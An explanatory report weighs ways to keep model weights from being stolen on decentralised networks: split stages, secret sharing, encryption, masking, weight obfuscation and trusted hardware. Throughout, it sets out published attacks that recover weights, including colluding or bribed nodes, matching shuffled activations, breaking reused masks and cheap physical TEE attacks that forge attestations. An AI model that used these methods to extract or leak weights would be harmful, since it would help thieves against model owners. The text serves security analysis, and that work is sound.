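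The risk of theft rises as steeply with a coalition's combined share of the nodes as it does with a single thief's. In the network with ten replicas, someone with 1% of the nodes has practically no chance of collecting the whole model within any 90-second period, even over a year. Five such people who share their copies would probably succeed within a day. They wouldn't need false identities, so checking passports would not stop them.

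A thief could also rent the machines. Long and colleagues require each participant to prove that they have a machine that can run a stage, so each extra identity costs at least as much as renting a machine. Suppose the network has 320 places and a pool of 3,200 nodes. A thief who wanted 5% of the pool would need 160 machines. Renting them for a day at $3 an hour each would cost about $11,500, which is very little for a model that cost $100 million to train.

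Proof-of-stake systems limit false identities by tying influence to the amount of money people lock up, so dividing that money among many names doesn't increase their influence. A network could similarly require a deposit for each node. That would deter bad work, as Long intended, but the network would have no reason to keep the deposit of a thief who did the work correctly and secretly saved a copy. All replicas of a stage are identical, so even a stolen model found for sale wouldn't show which nodes had leaked it.

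The deposit then costs the thief only the interest. At $10,000 per node, the thief would have to lock up $1.6 million, which costs about $220 a day at 5% annual interest. Even if the network held deposits for a full year, it would have to require $1.25 million per node to make theft cost $10 million in interest, a tenth of the training bill, and honest owners would have to deposit that much too.

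Deposits have limits even against misbehaviour that a network can detect. *On Sybil Proofness in Restaking Networks* studies systems where one deposit backs several services. It proves that no single rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both kinds of false-identity attack it considers.

A buyer without any machines could steal the model by paying one owner at each stage to save a copy at an agreed moment. The copies would fit together because they came from the same step. Suppose a model worth $100 million has 32 stages with ten replicas of each, and the 320 owners hold equal shares worth $312,500 each. If every seller expected the theft to make their share worthless and demanded full compensation, one copy of every stage would cost $10 million. With 100 replicas of each stage, each share would be a tenth as large and the price would fall to $1 million. The sellers might well accept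 less, since each knows the buyer can go to another owner with the same stage.

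## Masking and encrypting the weights

Each node in a UPM can read its own stage, so attacks begin with a thief copying stages. Cryptography can prevent this by letting machines calculate with numbers that none of them can read. Long and colleagues ruled it out for large models because it takes too much computation. The strongest methods are too slow, and most of the faster ones reveal something about the weights that an attacker can use.

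The ideal method would scramble a whole program so that anyone could run it but nobody could read it. A network could then hand out the scrambled model freely. Cryptographers know how to do this in principle, but even a tiny program becomes large and slow to run. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that scrambling a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 takes 23.5 minutes, and that the result fills 11.6 GB and takes 77 seconds to run.

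### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing about it on their own. Suppose a weight is 7 and the arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 107 counts as 7. One node gets a random number, say 58, and another gets 49, because 58 + 49 = 107. The first node gets no information about the weight from 58, because every possible weight can be made by adding some second share to 58.

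The nodes can calculate with their shares. To multiply the weight by 3, each node multiplies its own share by 3. The first gets 174, which counts as 74, and the second gets 147, which counts as 47. These add up to 121, which counts as 21, or 7 × 3. Real systems wrap round at a much larger number and turn decimals into whole numbers by scaling and rounding them.

This is a simple case of multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate a result together without showing each other their secret numbers. A neural network is harder to run this way because the activations have to stay secret too. If a layer had only one weight, a node that saw 3 go in and 21 come out could work out that the weight is 7. A real layer has millions of weights, but someone with enough inputs and outputs can solve for them in the same way.

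The nodes therefore hold shares of both the weight, w₁ + w₂, and the activation, x₁ + x₂. Multiplying the two sums gives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁. Each node can calculate one of the first two terms alone, but the last two combine numbers from different nodes, so the nodes have to exchange disguised messages to calculate them.

If the two nodes show each other their shares, they have the model. If the network assigns shares at random, a thief who controls 5% of its nodes has a 1 in 400 chance of holding both. Splitting each weight among ten nodes reduces the chance of holding every share to about 1 in 10 trillion, but the calculation then stops if any of the ten drops out. Some schemes let any six of the ten complete the calculation, but then any six can also steal the model. Each node also needs enough memory for a share of every weight in its group's part of the model.

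Secret sharing resists the piecewise Sybil attack better than UPMs do. The nodes can refresh their shares by adding a random number to one and subtracting it from the other. Adding 30 to 58 and subtracting it from 49 gives 88 and 19, which still add up to 107. A thief who combines the old 58 with the new 19 gets 77, which is unrelated to the weight. Further training can't repair this, because either share alone is only a random number, whereas a UPM stage still contains much of what the model learned.

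### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers that it cannot decrypt. In a toy version with the secret key 13, the owner encrypts a weight of 7 as 7 × 13 = 91. A node multiplies 91 by 3 and returns 273, and the owner divides by 13 to get 21, which is 7 × 3. This toy version would be easy to break, and secure versions need far more computation.

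*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to compute on encrypted data. In the more common one, the customer encrypts the input and the model's owner runs the model on it. This hides the customer's text but does not protect the weights on a decentralised network, because the machine running the model can read them. In the other, the owner encrypts the weights, sends them to a node and keeps the key. The node returns an encrypted result, which the owner decrypts.

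The owner therefore has to take part in every request, and anyone who obtains both the key and the encrypted weights can recover the model. A network with no owner would have to split the key among its participants, and if enough of them colluded, they could use it.

Ren and colleagues cite an early system, CryptoNets, that took 250 seconds to run a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Their own system encrypts only the neurons that matter most to the model's accuracy, which reduces time and memory by up to 97%. The user can read the other weights, so the protection depends on how hard it is to replace the encrypted ones. They tested it on image models, which are much smaller than today's language models.

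### Why a few simple steps take most of the time

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing work well for addition and multiplication, the only operations required to multiply by a weight matrix. But language models also have non-linear steps, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and GELU, which shrinks most negative numbers almost to zero. An ordinary chip computes these quickly. When the numbers are encrypted or secret-shared, machines have to approximate these steps with long chains of multiplications, or compare numbers without having access to their values.

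In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a linear layer typically needs two rounds of communication, while a non-linear layer needs dozens. In the studies they cite, non-linear layers account for 75% to 90% of total latency.

This is particularly bad for machines on home connections. Suppose a model has 32 layers with four non-linear steps each, every step takes 30 rounds, and a round takes 35 milliseconds. The nodes would spend 134 seconds per token waiting for messages, however fast their chips were.

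### What a million tokens would cost

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) lists several earlier results. One system based on multi-party computation took about five minutes per token with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight model from 2023. Another, BumbleBee, took about eight. THOR needed about ten minutes on a GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. Iron exchanged about 285 GB of data, and BOLT about 60 GB.

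Newer systems are much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports running BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, on 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds using two GPUs, one for each party. The best earlier system of its kind took 4.0 seconds. *ENSI* (2025) handled inputs of 2,048 tokens with a 700-million-weight version of LLaMA-3, which it describes as the largest known scale for secure inference.

None of these sources gives a price, but one can estimate it from the speeds. If all the machines in a system together rent for $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost:

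| System | Model | Speed | Machine cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B | 8 minutes per token written | $400,000 |
| The five-minute system | LLaMA-7B | 5 minutes per token written | $250,000 |
| THOR | BERT-base | 10 minutes per 128 tokens read | $3,900 |
| FuseFSS | BERT-large | 3.0 seconds per 128 tokens read | $20 |

The earlier prices of $1 per million tokens in a data centre and $2 on the network assume a GPU that handles many requests at once, which these tests didn't do. *SecureInfer* (2025) offers a fairer comparison. Its system, which keeps only the most sensitive calculations in secure hardware, produced 8.44 tokens a second at 2.06 times the latency of an unprotected GPU. That implies about 17 tokens a second without protection, or $48 per million tokens at $3 an hour. The five-minute system is still about 5,000 times as expensive as the unprotected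 GPU.

The $20 for FuseFSS leaves out most of the cost. Each run exchanges 2.4 GB of data and uses 37 GB of keys generated in advance, so a million tokens requires 19 TB of data and 290 TB of keys. At one cent per gigabyte, exchanging the data alone would cost $186. Each FuseFSS run would also spend 95 seconds sending data on the slowest connection that Pluralis accepted in its May run, about 200 megabits a second.

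FuseFSS also processes all 128 tokens together, while a chatbot has to write them one at a time. A chatbot would also use a far larger model than BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights. In systems of this kind, a third party usually generates the keys and could read the weights by colluding with either of the other two parties.

Secure hardware is much cheaper than cryptography. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that turning on an H100's built-in protection reduced throughput by only 4% to 8%. That would add less than 10 cents to a serving cost of $1. Cryptography would have to become thousands of times faster to compete, so it makes sense only for a network that doesn't trust the hardware.

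### Revealing shuffled activations

Because the non-linear steps are so slow, some systems leave them unencrypted. One party receives readable activations, does the non-linear step and returns the result encrypted. Li and colleagues report that such systems run tens of times faster. A thirtyfold gain would bring the five-minute system down to 10 seconds per token and about $8,300 per million tokens. Some of the gain must come from other savings, because removing 90% of the latency makes a system only ten times as fast.

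Anyone who could read the activations could work out the weights, so these systems shuffle the activations before exposing them. The activation function GELU still works on the shuffled list because it processes each number separately. A list of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, which is too many to guess.

Li and colleagues showed that a thief doesn't have to guess how the numbers were shuffled. Suppose the same prompt produces the list (0.31, −1.20, 0.75) and then, after a different shuffle, (0.7501, 0.3099, −1.2001). The thief can match the closest values to see which number moved where. The values differ slightly because the encrypted arithmetic rounds randomly. The thief needs these differences, because lists with identical values would provide only one equation. With enough matched inputs and outputs, the thief can solve for a layer's weights. The thief never learns the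 original order but doesn't need it, because a model whose weights are all consistently reordered gives the same answers.

The copying method was tested on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. Copying Pythia-70m took 32,768 queries, and the estimated cost of the queries at commercial prices was less than a dollar for either model.

| Perplexity of | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
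| The stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| The stolen copy after brief training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The further training took at most six minutes. In excludability terms, this puts the ratio close to zero for these two models.

The number of queries grows only in proportion to the model's widest layer. At the same rate, a 405-billion-weight Llama model would need about 850,000 queries. These would cost $68 at 20 tokens per query and $4 per million tokens. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and they haven't shown that the attack works at that size. In their test, the attacker was a customer who took part in the calculation. In a decentralised network, a node that handled the non-linear steps would see the same shuffled lists, and its owner could pay for the queries.

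### Keeping the most valuable part on a trusted machine

The owner can also keep a small part of each matrix and send out the rest. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing that part with singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In language models, a few patterns are much stronger than the others. Under SLIP, the owner keeps the strongest ones, for example 50 out of 4,096, on a trusted machine.

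The two machines then calculate each layer together. Suppose a weight of 7 consists of 5 on the trusted machine and 2 on the node, and the activation is 3:

1. The trusted machine adds a random mask, say 10, to the activation and sends 13 to the node.
2. The node returns 2 × 13 = 26.
3. The trusted machine subtracts the effect of the mask, 2 × 10 = 20, and is left with 6.
4. It adds its own part, 5 × 3 = 15, to get 21, the correct answer.

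Jain and colleagues, who include several of SLIP's creators, prove that the node learns nothing from these messages about the trusted machine's part. Because the arithmetic wraps round, a uniformly random mask makes every possible masked value equally likely, so the node could have generated the same kind of messages itself by picking random numbers. Jain and colleagues also add a random check that catches wrong answers with near certainty.

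The proof assumes that the node's part of the weights doesn't help a thief copy the model. Refael and colleagues offer experiments to support this. In the models they tested, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain layers in a single block could raise perplexity from about 10 to thousands. They also tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by fine-tuning it on a public dataset, but it still performed poorly when the trusted machine kept between 2.5% and 8% of the weights.

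A stronger attack may exist. The patterns are perpendicular to each other, so a thief can work out from the 4,046 exposed ones which directions the 50 hidden ones must use. Refael and colleagues use this argument to show that hiding a single pattern is not enough. With 50 hidden patterns in a square matrix, the thief still has to find a 50-by-50 table that describes how they fit together, which is 2,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Refael and colleagues split 70 matrices in the example they use to estimate speed, so a thief would need to find only 175,000 numbers in total. Rounding would blur the directions somewhat, but training so few numbers should take much less data than the fine-tuning they tested.

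SLIP also requires the trusted machine to do more than the 1.5% of operations that Refael and colleagues calculate, because their figure leaves out preparing the masks. To find the effect of a mask, the trusted machine must multiply it by the node's matrix, which takes as much arithmetic as the node's own work. With 70 of 224 matrices split, preparing new masks for each token would take about 31% of the model's arithmetic. The trusted machine must do this work, but can do it in advance.

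Their speed estimate has a similar problem. They estimate a total of 222 milliseconds, including 71 for sending data, and assume a network delay of 35 milliseconds. But each of the 70 split layers needs a message in each direction, so if every message takes 35 milliseconds, the delays alone add up to 4.9 seconds.

A network that trained its own model may have no machine that everyone trusts with this job. If a company such as Pluralis took on the job, it would have to take part in every answer, and a break-in at the company could expose the hidden parts.

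### Why reused masks fail

Masking takes less computation if a few masks are prepared in advance and mixed in random proportions. The trusted machine can then work out a mixture's effect by combining the known effects of the prepared masks in the same proportions, which avoids the large multiplication. SLIP's speed estimate appears to assume 50 stored masks, although SLIP's proof requires an independent random mask every time.

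*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed why this is dangerous. If every mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 0), the third number in a message is never disguised. Ten stored masks can cover only ten directions, while the LLaMA-3 8B activations they are meant to hide have 14,336. After seeing slightly more than ten masks, an attacker can work out which directions they cover and ignore those directions.

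They attacked a design based on TransLinkGuard, which keeps a secret reordering of the weights in secure hardware while an ordinary GPU does most of the computation. Recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take just over three hours. They list SLIP among the systems that use precomputed masks but did not attack it.

Using new masks prevents this attack but is slow. With eight requests at a time, the protected model produced 0.5 tokens a second with new masks and 18.6 with reused ones. At $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $1,700 with new masks and $45 with reused ones. The test used only one processor thread, so a better program could narrow the gap, but any program would still have to repeat the large multiplication that the GPU was supposed to take over.

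### Disguising the weights cheaply

Many systems disguise the weights before sending them to an untrusted GPU. A small area of secure hardware keeps the key and corrects the GPU's results. The correction has to take much less work than the original calculation, which greatly limits how well the system can hide the weights.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, analysed seven such schemes. All of them disguise the weights with one or more of four operations:

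- Reordering the columns of a matrix.
- Multiplying each column by a different number.
- Changing a small fraction of the weights.
- Adding a low-rank mask, which changes many weights but only along a few shared directions.

A thief can use the direction of a column, which none of these operations changes much. Reordering and scaling don't change it at all. For example, doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way. Changing a few weights changes the direction only slightly. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, the public model probably has a column in almost the same direction, such as (3.1, 3.9), and the thief can match the two.

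A low-rank mask changes the columns' directions more, but the thief can remove it. Suppose the columns are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the mask adds 5 to the third number of the first column and subtracts 2 from the third number of the second. The thief sees (1, 2, 5) and (3, 0, −1). Once the thief notices that the mask affects only the third number, they can drop it and still read the first two numbers of each column, (1, 2) and (3, 0).

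ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme, combines such a mask with scaling and reordering. Its designers argued that undoing this was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers widely believe to be very difficult. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like that problem, which doesn't show that the equations are hard to solve.

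Liu and colleagues then broke the scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio. It finds and removes the mask, matches the columns with those of the public model, and estimates their original sizes. In six tests, the attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column order without querying the protected model. The accuracy of the copied text and image classifiers was within 1.59 percentage points of that of the originals.

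A mask that covers more directions protects better. In a test on BERT-base, which is 768 numbers wide, copies of the model agreed with the original on 95.5% of answers when the mask covered 64 directions. At 512 directions, agreement fell to 48%, about chance for this two-choice task. But correcting for a 512-direction mask in a square matrix takes about 786,000 multiplications per token, compared with 590,000 for the original calculation, so the secure hardware would do less work by running the layer itself.

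Zhou and colleagues attacked all four operations combined, and report that their attack, Collapse, produced accurate copies of protected models. Collapse compares at least four disguised versions of the same matrix to remove the mask, then uses a public model and a small amount of training data to repair the rest. Many systems change their keys regularly to stop thieves from collecting information, but every new key gives Collapse another version to compare.

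They also propose two new operations that mix rows and columns. These reduced Collapse's success to about that of an attacker who sees only the model's answers, but they tested the operations only against the original version of the attack. Someone who knew about the operations might adapt the attack, as Liu and colleagues did when ArrowCloak blocked an earlier one.

### How UPM transforms compare

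UPM transforms are much harder to remove than these disguises because they are dense, meaning that every number in the transform can affect the result. They resemble the masks in Mao, Zhao and colleagues' *Amulet* (2025), which multiplies each weight matrix by random matrices on both sides. Amulet also hides the non-linear steps, and the protected model takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run. UPMs add less running time, partly because each node does its non-linear steps in the normal way, on numbers the node's owner can read.

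| What the attacks use | Cheap disguises | UPMs with orthogonal transforms |
|---|---|---|
| Columns that keep their direction | Reordering and scaling leave them | The transforms hide them |
| A mask with only a few directions | Low-rank masks have this weakness | The transforms cover every direction |
| Several disguised versions of a matrix | New keys provide them | A thief can get them by rejoining the same stage |
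| A similar public model | Fine-tuned public models have one | Only some models have one |

Orthogonal transforms preserve some information about the original matrix. In the earlier two-number example, the first stage's matrix had the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a quarter turn changed them to (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). The rows point in new directions, but their lengths, the 45-degree angle between them and the matrix's singular values (about 1.62 and 0.62) are unchanged.

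A thief can use singular values to recognise a stage they have copied before, even if the network hides the stage's number. That would help with the attack that compares two copies of one stage. But singular values don't reveal the weights, because a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide has 16.8 million weights and only 4,096 singular values.

The network could hide the singular values with transforms that also stretch the activations. But a transform that stretches or shrinks activations by at most 1% can't change any singular value by more than 1%. It would take many such transforms to disguise the matrix, and rounding errors would build up.

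A public base model is a more serious problem. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, a thief could compare each stolen stage with the same layers of the public version and calculate the transform that best lines them up. In Llama 3.2 1B, a transform has 4.2 million unknown numbers, while a single large matrix in a layer provides 16.8 million equations. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the calculated transform should be close to the real one. If the thief did this for every stage, the stages would roughly fit each other, no matter when the thief copied them.

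Dense transforms and stretching don't prevent this, because the thief can solve for any matrix. UPMs are therefore a poor choice for a company that wants to sell a specialised version of an open-weight model. They suit a network that trains its own model from scratch, provided it never publishes or leaks a complete early version. A thief could use an early version in place of the public model, though the attack would work less well the more the weights had changed since.

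## Secure hardware owned by the person it must keep out

Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), lets a node compute with unencrypted weights at nearly full speed, which cryptography doesn't allow. The systems that disguise weights for an untrusted GPU use a small TEE to hold their keys, but a TEE can also hold a whole model. But on a decentralised network, the person who would gain most from breaking into the chip has physical access to it.

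### What the hardware protects

On a server, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with other programs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also makes SGX, which protects a single program. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the server's operating system never receives, so an owner with full control of the software should see only scrambled data.

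A large model also needs GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to them. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs in the same machine. Gaming cards such as the RTX 3070 don't have this mode, so a network that requires it excludes most home computers.

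Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted there on both the H100 and the newer Blackwell chips, and only access rules stop other programs from reading them. Chrapek and colleagues agree about the H100 but write that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, though they had no B100 to test. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because NVIDIA's system is proprietary, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues found it difficult to inspect (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

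Nobody outside a TEE can see what it is running, so the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement about the code. As the software starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. Changing even one line of the program changes the measurement.

### How an encrypted model reaches a node

A model's owner can use attestation to decide which machines may unlock it. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protection, released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). WCM "protects the model from the customer", as OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique put it in Pogorelec (2026), *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, whereas most TEE products protect a customer's data from whoever runs the model.

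Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. On a decentralised network, it would work like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights. Anyone can store the encrypted file, including the owner of the node.
2. The owner writes a policy that lists the measurements of approved programs and the hardware evidence each node must provide. The owner and the operator of a key service both sign it, and the key service keeps the decryption key.
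3. A node starts an approved program in its TEE and asks for the key. The key service replies with a challenge, a number that works only once, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the challenge, the program's measurement and a new public key made inside the TEE. The GPU provides its own attestation if the policy requires one.
5. The key service checks the signatures, looks for the measurement on its list and makes sure that nobody has revoked the chip's certificates. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only this TEE can open it.
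6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts serving. It must renew its permission at regular intervals. If it fails to, it has to stop and wipe the key.

Siddique ran the public example with two measurements, and the service released the key only for the approved one. But the example runs in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, so it tests the rules for releasing the key but not the hardware. The standard's 91 public tests also don't test the hardware, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

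OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the software works with real chips, but they don't show whether a chip stays secure when a stranger has physical possession of it, because a cloud customer can't touch the server.

### Whom the network has to trust

The chip maker certifies the keys that sign attestations, so it could vouch for a fake TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their chips, and that a government could demand them. The essay calls this speculative. It was written by an employee of Ritual, a company building a TEE network.

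The program's author matters just as much, because an attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program with a function that exports the weights can still run that function inside the TEE. The measurement may also cover less than the model's owner expects. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a common set-up in which the attestation covers a machine's base software but not the programs that start later. Two programs on the same machine then have the same attestation, and one could collect the other's key. Confidential AI, which sells such a system, had to add a separate identity for each program.

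Whoever runs the key service can give the key away. A network could avoid relying on one company by using secret sharing to divide the key among, say, nine parties, so that any five can release it but four learn nothing about it. Each party checks the attestation for itself and sends its encrypted share to the TEE. If each party has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least five being corrupt is about 1 in 1,100. The service also keeps working with four parties offline.

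This protects the key only until it is released. All nine parties check the same signature from the same chip maker, so a convincing forgery would fool them all. After the release, every node that serves the whole model has the whole key. As with replicas of a stage, more operators help a network catch wrong answers, but each is another place to steal the secret, according to the essay from Ritual.

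If each of N sites has an independent 1% chance per year of having the model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is 10% for ten sites, 63% for 100 and 96% for 320.

When a network trains its own model, there is no owner to encrypt the finished weights. The nodes would have to train inside TEEs from the beginning, using keys that the TEEs generate themselves.

### Attacks by someone who has the machine

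Chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where guards keep out anyone who wants to tamper with the hardware. The chip makers don't promise protection from someone who can open the case. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that such a person needs little equipment to attack a TEE. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are generations of server memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
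|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A key that signs attestations, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel keys that sign attestations, in about 15 minutes, and a signing key from a program in an AMD TEE |
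| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, the contents of a protected virtual machine and a forged attestation |

Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build it from second-hand parts. The $159 for DDRop excludes labour and research, but De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) have published their designs in *DDRop*, so a thief wouldn't have to repeat most of the research.

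For a model's owner, the forged attestations are the worst result. A thief with one doesn't have to extract the weights from a TEE, because the key service will send the decryption key to a program running without any protection. Pogorelec notes that WCM has no defence against this, since a signature made by a thief with the chip's key looks the same as one made by the chip.

Requiring a GPU attestation as well doesn't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They did this with dstack, the software that Phala uses to run programs in TEEs. One of the two applications they broke was a front end for a language model.

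The nodes that process transactions on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contract data private, all share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node's TEE and could use it to get the master key for the whole network. An earlier attack, WireTap, affected both Secret and Phala, and SecurityWeek reports that forged attestations let the researchers decrypt contract data across both networks. One compromised node would likewise be enough to leak a closed model's weights.

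The chip makers do not plan to fix this on existing hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, and told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. Existing machines will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

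An operator also controls all the ordinary software on the server, and some attacks require only that control. *Mior* (2026) presents one on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read protected memory or forge attestations. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a software attack on TDX. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of such attacks includes HyperTheft, which took a model's weights in 2024. Chip makers can often fix software flaws with an update, and a key service can then refuse machines that lack it, but a network has to expect some period of exposure each time.

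### What a theft would cost

A thief gains from a physical attack if it costs less than training an equal model. For a model that costs $100 million to train and sits whole on each node, the comparison is very one-sided:

| What the thief pays for | Cost | Share of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| The parts for DDRop, if the thief already has a suitable server | $159 | 0.0002% |
| The equipment for TEE.fail, with the same server | $1,000 | 0.001% |
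| Equipment, a $300,000 server and $200,000 for a specialist | $501,000 | 0.5% |
| A $1 million bribe to a data-centre employee | $1 million | 1% |

The costs of the server, the specialist and the bribe are guesses. But the true total would have to be about 20 times the estimated $501,000 for the theft to cost a tenth of the training run, the threshold that Long and colleagues consider safe. The thief can also resell the server, or earn money by keeping it on the network.

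The result is less clear for a small model. Repeating Pluralis' May run would cost about $53,000, so nobody would buy a $300,000 server to steal its model. Someone who already had such a server would still save nearly the whole $53,000 by stealing the model.

A TEE whose owner is willing to attack it therefore gives an excludability ratio close to zero. It may still keep out most people, who lack the skill or don't want to break the law, which is useful when the secret is one customer's prompt. But to protect the weights, the network has to keep out everybody, because one thief can sell the model to all the others.

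### Keeping strangers away from the machines

The simplest defence is to admit only machines in guarded data centres, because all four physical attacks require somebody to install a device on the server. According to Ritual's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have great difficulty getting in, but an insider could still install a device. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop requires one brief visit to the server and then runs entirely in software. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get that access.

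The network then needs a way to verify where each machine is, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. Someone could run Google's published start-up software on a server in a basement, and the attestation would look exactly like one from Google's cloud. Phala (2025) conceded this in its response to TEE.fail, writing that "attestation alone doesn't prove where your confidential workloads actually run", though it also said its customers were fully protected.

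There are several ways to add the missing proof:

- The operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular chip. Microsoft's cloud already does something similar. Intel has published a standard for it, Platform Ownership Endorsement, but when the essay appeared the tools weren't available, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
- *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a version that works across different makes of TEE, in which an organisation endorses its own machines.
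- Independent witnesses can visit. A project called Proof of Cloud, which Phala, Secret and NEAR support, sends people to verify that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. Every processor needs its own check, so this is hard to do for thousands of machines. The project also plans automatic checks but had not deployed them.

All of these limit participation to approved operators instead of letting anyone join. The WireTap paper advises networks not to let arbitrary people join as trusted nodes. The essay found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Flashbots, which runs a TEE network for assembling Ethereum blocks, hopes to open participation to any machine "provably hosted in approved datacenters". That would let in many hosting companies, but not someone with a server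 at home.

Accepting only approved data centres would also remove much of the network's price advantage, because it would have to pay data-centre prices. In the earlier pricing example, a network of idle machines could serve a million tokens for $0.50, compared with $1 in a data centre. The approved operators may also be few enough for one government to reach them all.

Changing keys more often gives up less openness but does little to protect weights. If a network revokes a stolen attestation key, the thief can attack the same chip again, with a wait of only 15 minutes. Resetting an Intel server gives it a new identity and cancels any endorsement of the old one, but somebody has to notice the theft first. Encrypting the weights under a new key doesn't protect a copy the thief has already decrypted. WCM's renewal rule has the same weakness, because a thief who controls the program won't wipe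 anything.

### Splitting the model between TEEs

TEEs protect the weights better if no single TEE holds the whole model. The network can divide the model into stages, encrypt each stage under a separate key and keep changing the weights, as in Long and colleagues' Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs).

Each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. UPMs rely on nodes to delete old transforms, which nobody can check on an ordinary machine, but an attestation can confirm that a node is running code that deletes them. A TEE also hides from the node's owner the activations and stage weights needed to calculate a bridge matrix. A physical attack on one TEE exposes only one stage of the model.

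The thief's share of the network, which determines how quickly they can collect all the stages, then includes only the machines they have broken into. In the earlier example of a 3,200-node pool, a thief needed 160 machines, which they could rent for about $11,500 a day. Renting no longer works if the attack requires access to the hardware. Buying 160 servers, each with one suitable GPU, would cost $6.4 million at $40,000 per server. The thief could resell most of that hardware, which would reduce the cost of the theft, but it would still be far more than $159.

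This depends on a rule that each physical chip can fill only one place. Without it, a thief could use a key extracted from one chip to sign attestations for 160 imaginary machines. Intel's attestations include an identifier for the processor, so the network could enforce the rule, though it would have to check every new node against all the others. Nobody appears to have built or tested UPMs inside TEEs.

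### What TEE networks protect today

Phala, NEAR AI and Chutes use TEEs to protect prompts. The models they are known to serve are open-weight, with the doubtful exception of Qwen3.8-Max on Chutes. None of these networks clearly sells a closed-weight model whose owner depends on the TEE to keep the weights secret.

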